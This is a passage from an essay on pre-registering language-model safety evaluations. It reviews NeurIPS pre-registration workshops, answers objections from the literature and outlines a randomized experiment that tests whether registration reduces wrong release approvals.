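Machine learning researchers have tried registered reports too. After a small trial in computer vision in 2019, organisers ran workshops in 2020 and 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In *The pre-registration workshop*, the organisers, Albanie, Henriques and colleagues, explain that the usual system rewards researchers for beating the best existing score, so negative results go unpublished and other groups waste time rediscovering them. At the workshops, researchers whose proposals were accepted ran the experiments and submitted a full paper, which reviewers checked for a good-faith attempt to carry out the plan.

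The 2020 workshop led to 23 papers, which appear in PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2020). The website of the 2021 workshop, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, lists ten accepted proposals, but only three became papers in the proceedings, according to *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021* (2021), a page in the bibliographic database dblp. Dblp's page for the series, *NIPS Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, lists no later volumes.

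The seven missing papers may have appeared elsewhere or missed the deadline, or their authors may have lost interest. An offer to publish negative results doesn't ensure that anyone will write them up. The list of accepted proposals at least shows readers what is missing, which an ordinary conference does not. The workshops don't show whether the format made findings more reliable, because nobody ran a matching set of experiments without it.

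### Objections and replies

*Good theory matters more than timing.* *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (Bell and Kampman, 2021) describes a view among theorists that psychology's problems come partly from theories too loose to make predictions that could fail. Recording a lucky guess in advance doesn't make it a good explanation, and a prediction that follows strictly from a theory follows just as well after the data arrive. This is a serious objection to relying on pre-registration in explanatory science. It matters less for a release decision, where the developer is estimating the size of a difference and no theory dictates the margin, the judge or the test. Theory becomes important again when someone wants to know whether the result will hold for untried attacks.

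*Plans hinder discovery.* *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents the debate as a dialogue between two invented philosophers. The sceptic points to a 2019 study which found that a language model trained on many languages transferred knowledge between them, most easily when their structures were similar. The researchers could hardly have listed in advance every pattern that turned out to matter. The usual reply, which Vaccaro also gives, is that researchers may explore freely if they label the results as exploratory.

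That answers the objection as far as the rules go, but if reviewers come to favour pre-registered papers, supervisors may still steer students towards safe, confirmatory projects to help their careers. In psychology, at least, pre-registered papers don't seem to be dull. In the matched comparison they averaged 18.3 citations, against 15.1 for papers that weren't pre-registered, and reviews took about as long. Language model safety would suffer if people stopped looking for strange new failures because they had no hypothesis to register, so the requirement should apply to the claims used in a release decision and not to the search for weaknesses.

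A registered plan can still be a bad test, because registration doesn't correct a poor judge or a misleading set of prompts. Even a sensible plan tests only one of many reasonable set-ups, so Bell and Kampman suggest a *multiverse analysis*, which reports the results of all of them. Vaccaro adds that the plan should specify a rule for combining those results, such as taking the average or the worst case. The worst case is the better choice for a severe harm, since users are exposed to whichever settings are in use.

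Neither remedy helps if every alternative measures the wrong thing. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for reporting AI evaluations, covers whether, before building a test, its developers publicly registered what it would measure and how they would choose its tasks. Registering these plans makes it harder to build a test around a result the developers already have. It doesn't ensure that they choose a good measure, so someone still needs to review the plan critically.

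*Developers may register many plans and publish one.* They can also look at some data first and register only the hypothesis that seems to be working. Søgaard and colleagues give the example of Hippocrates, who examines ten wounded soldiers with two hypotheses in mind, sees that only one is doing well, and registers that one. His registration is genuine but leaves out the failed hypothesis. The pilot history in Vaccaro's template is meant to prevent this. Vaccaro accepts that dishonest researchers can lie about it, but argues that a written record makes lying riskier.

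*Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026), which reported a negative result, published its plans as dated files and also recorded each attempt in a catalogue that researchers could add to but not delete from. A developer could do the same for safety tests, so that anyone reading about a success could count the failures. Such a catalogue can still have gaps. This one lacked a 2026 paper that had already covered part of one of the study's results, because nobody had added it.

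*Public commitment creates its own bias.* The sceptic in the dialogue argues that people who make a public prediction will defend it, and may p-hack more as a result. This argument has some merit, but a developer who wants to release a model is already committed to the model. A fixed test and a written decision for each outcome leave the developer less room to act on that commitment, especially if someone outside the product team runs the analysis.

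The sceptic also thinks that negative results are rare in language technology because they are harder to prove. A technique "works" if it helps in one setting, but showing that it doesn't work would require trying every setting. Safety claims have the same asymmetry, because a model that resists every jailbreak tried so far may still be vulnerable to another. A non-inferiority test avoids this problem because its claim is narrow enough to establish with a finite number of prompts.

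Søgaard and colleagues propose pre-registration only for research where people can tolerate little risk of error. In most language technology, they argue, a false finding wastes some computing time and other researchers soon correct it, whereas errors in legal or medical systems can hurt people. On this reasoning, a reviewer could reject an unregistered paper if it tested a hypothesis about a high-risk application. Comparing the safety of models before a release tests such a hypothesis, at least when the harm is serious, so even people sceptical of pre-registration in general have reason to want it here.

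### How to test it on language model evaluations

Nobody seems to have measured whether pre-registration makes evaluations of language models more accurate. The closest evidence is the study of six students, several of whom might have reported over-optimistic results without the pre-registration form. But the study had no comparison group working without the form, and the students had only 90 minutes and one task, predicting depression in teenagers.

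An experiment could settle the question more directly than any study in medicine or psychology has, because the experimenters could know the right answer. An outside laboratory would prepare a reference model and two candidates, one exactly as safe as the reference and the other worse by slightly more than the margin. It would confirm the true differences using far more prompts than any participating team of evaluators could. The teams would then recommend whether to release each candidate. To imitate the pressure of a launch, they would receive a bonus for every approval.

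The laboratory would assign the teams at random to three groups:

- Teams in the first group work as they normally would.
- Those in the second write a full plan before they see any responses, but keep it private and may change it.
- Those in the third register the same kind of plan and have to report every deviation.

Teams would be assigned at random so that the results don't reflect careful people choosing to pre-register. The second group is included because planning ahead might account for most of the benefit, in which case a public registry would add little. The main outcome would be the share of teams that approve the unacceptable candidate. The laboratory should also count how many teams reject the acceptable one, since a group that rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

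If 40% of teams would normally approve the unacceptable candidate and registration cut that to 15%, the experiment would need about 47 teams in each group for 80% power, or 141 across the three groups. Recruiting that many teams would be expensive. Language model agents could replace them for much less money, and the results would be useful wherever agents already carry out evaluations, but agents may not respond to a bonus or an approaching launch date as people do.
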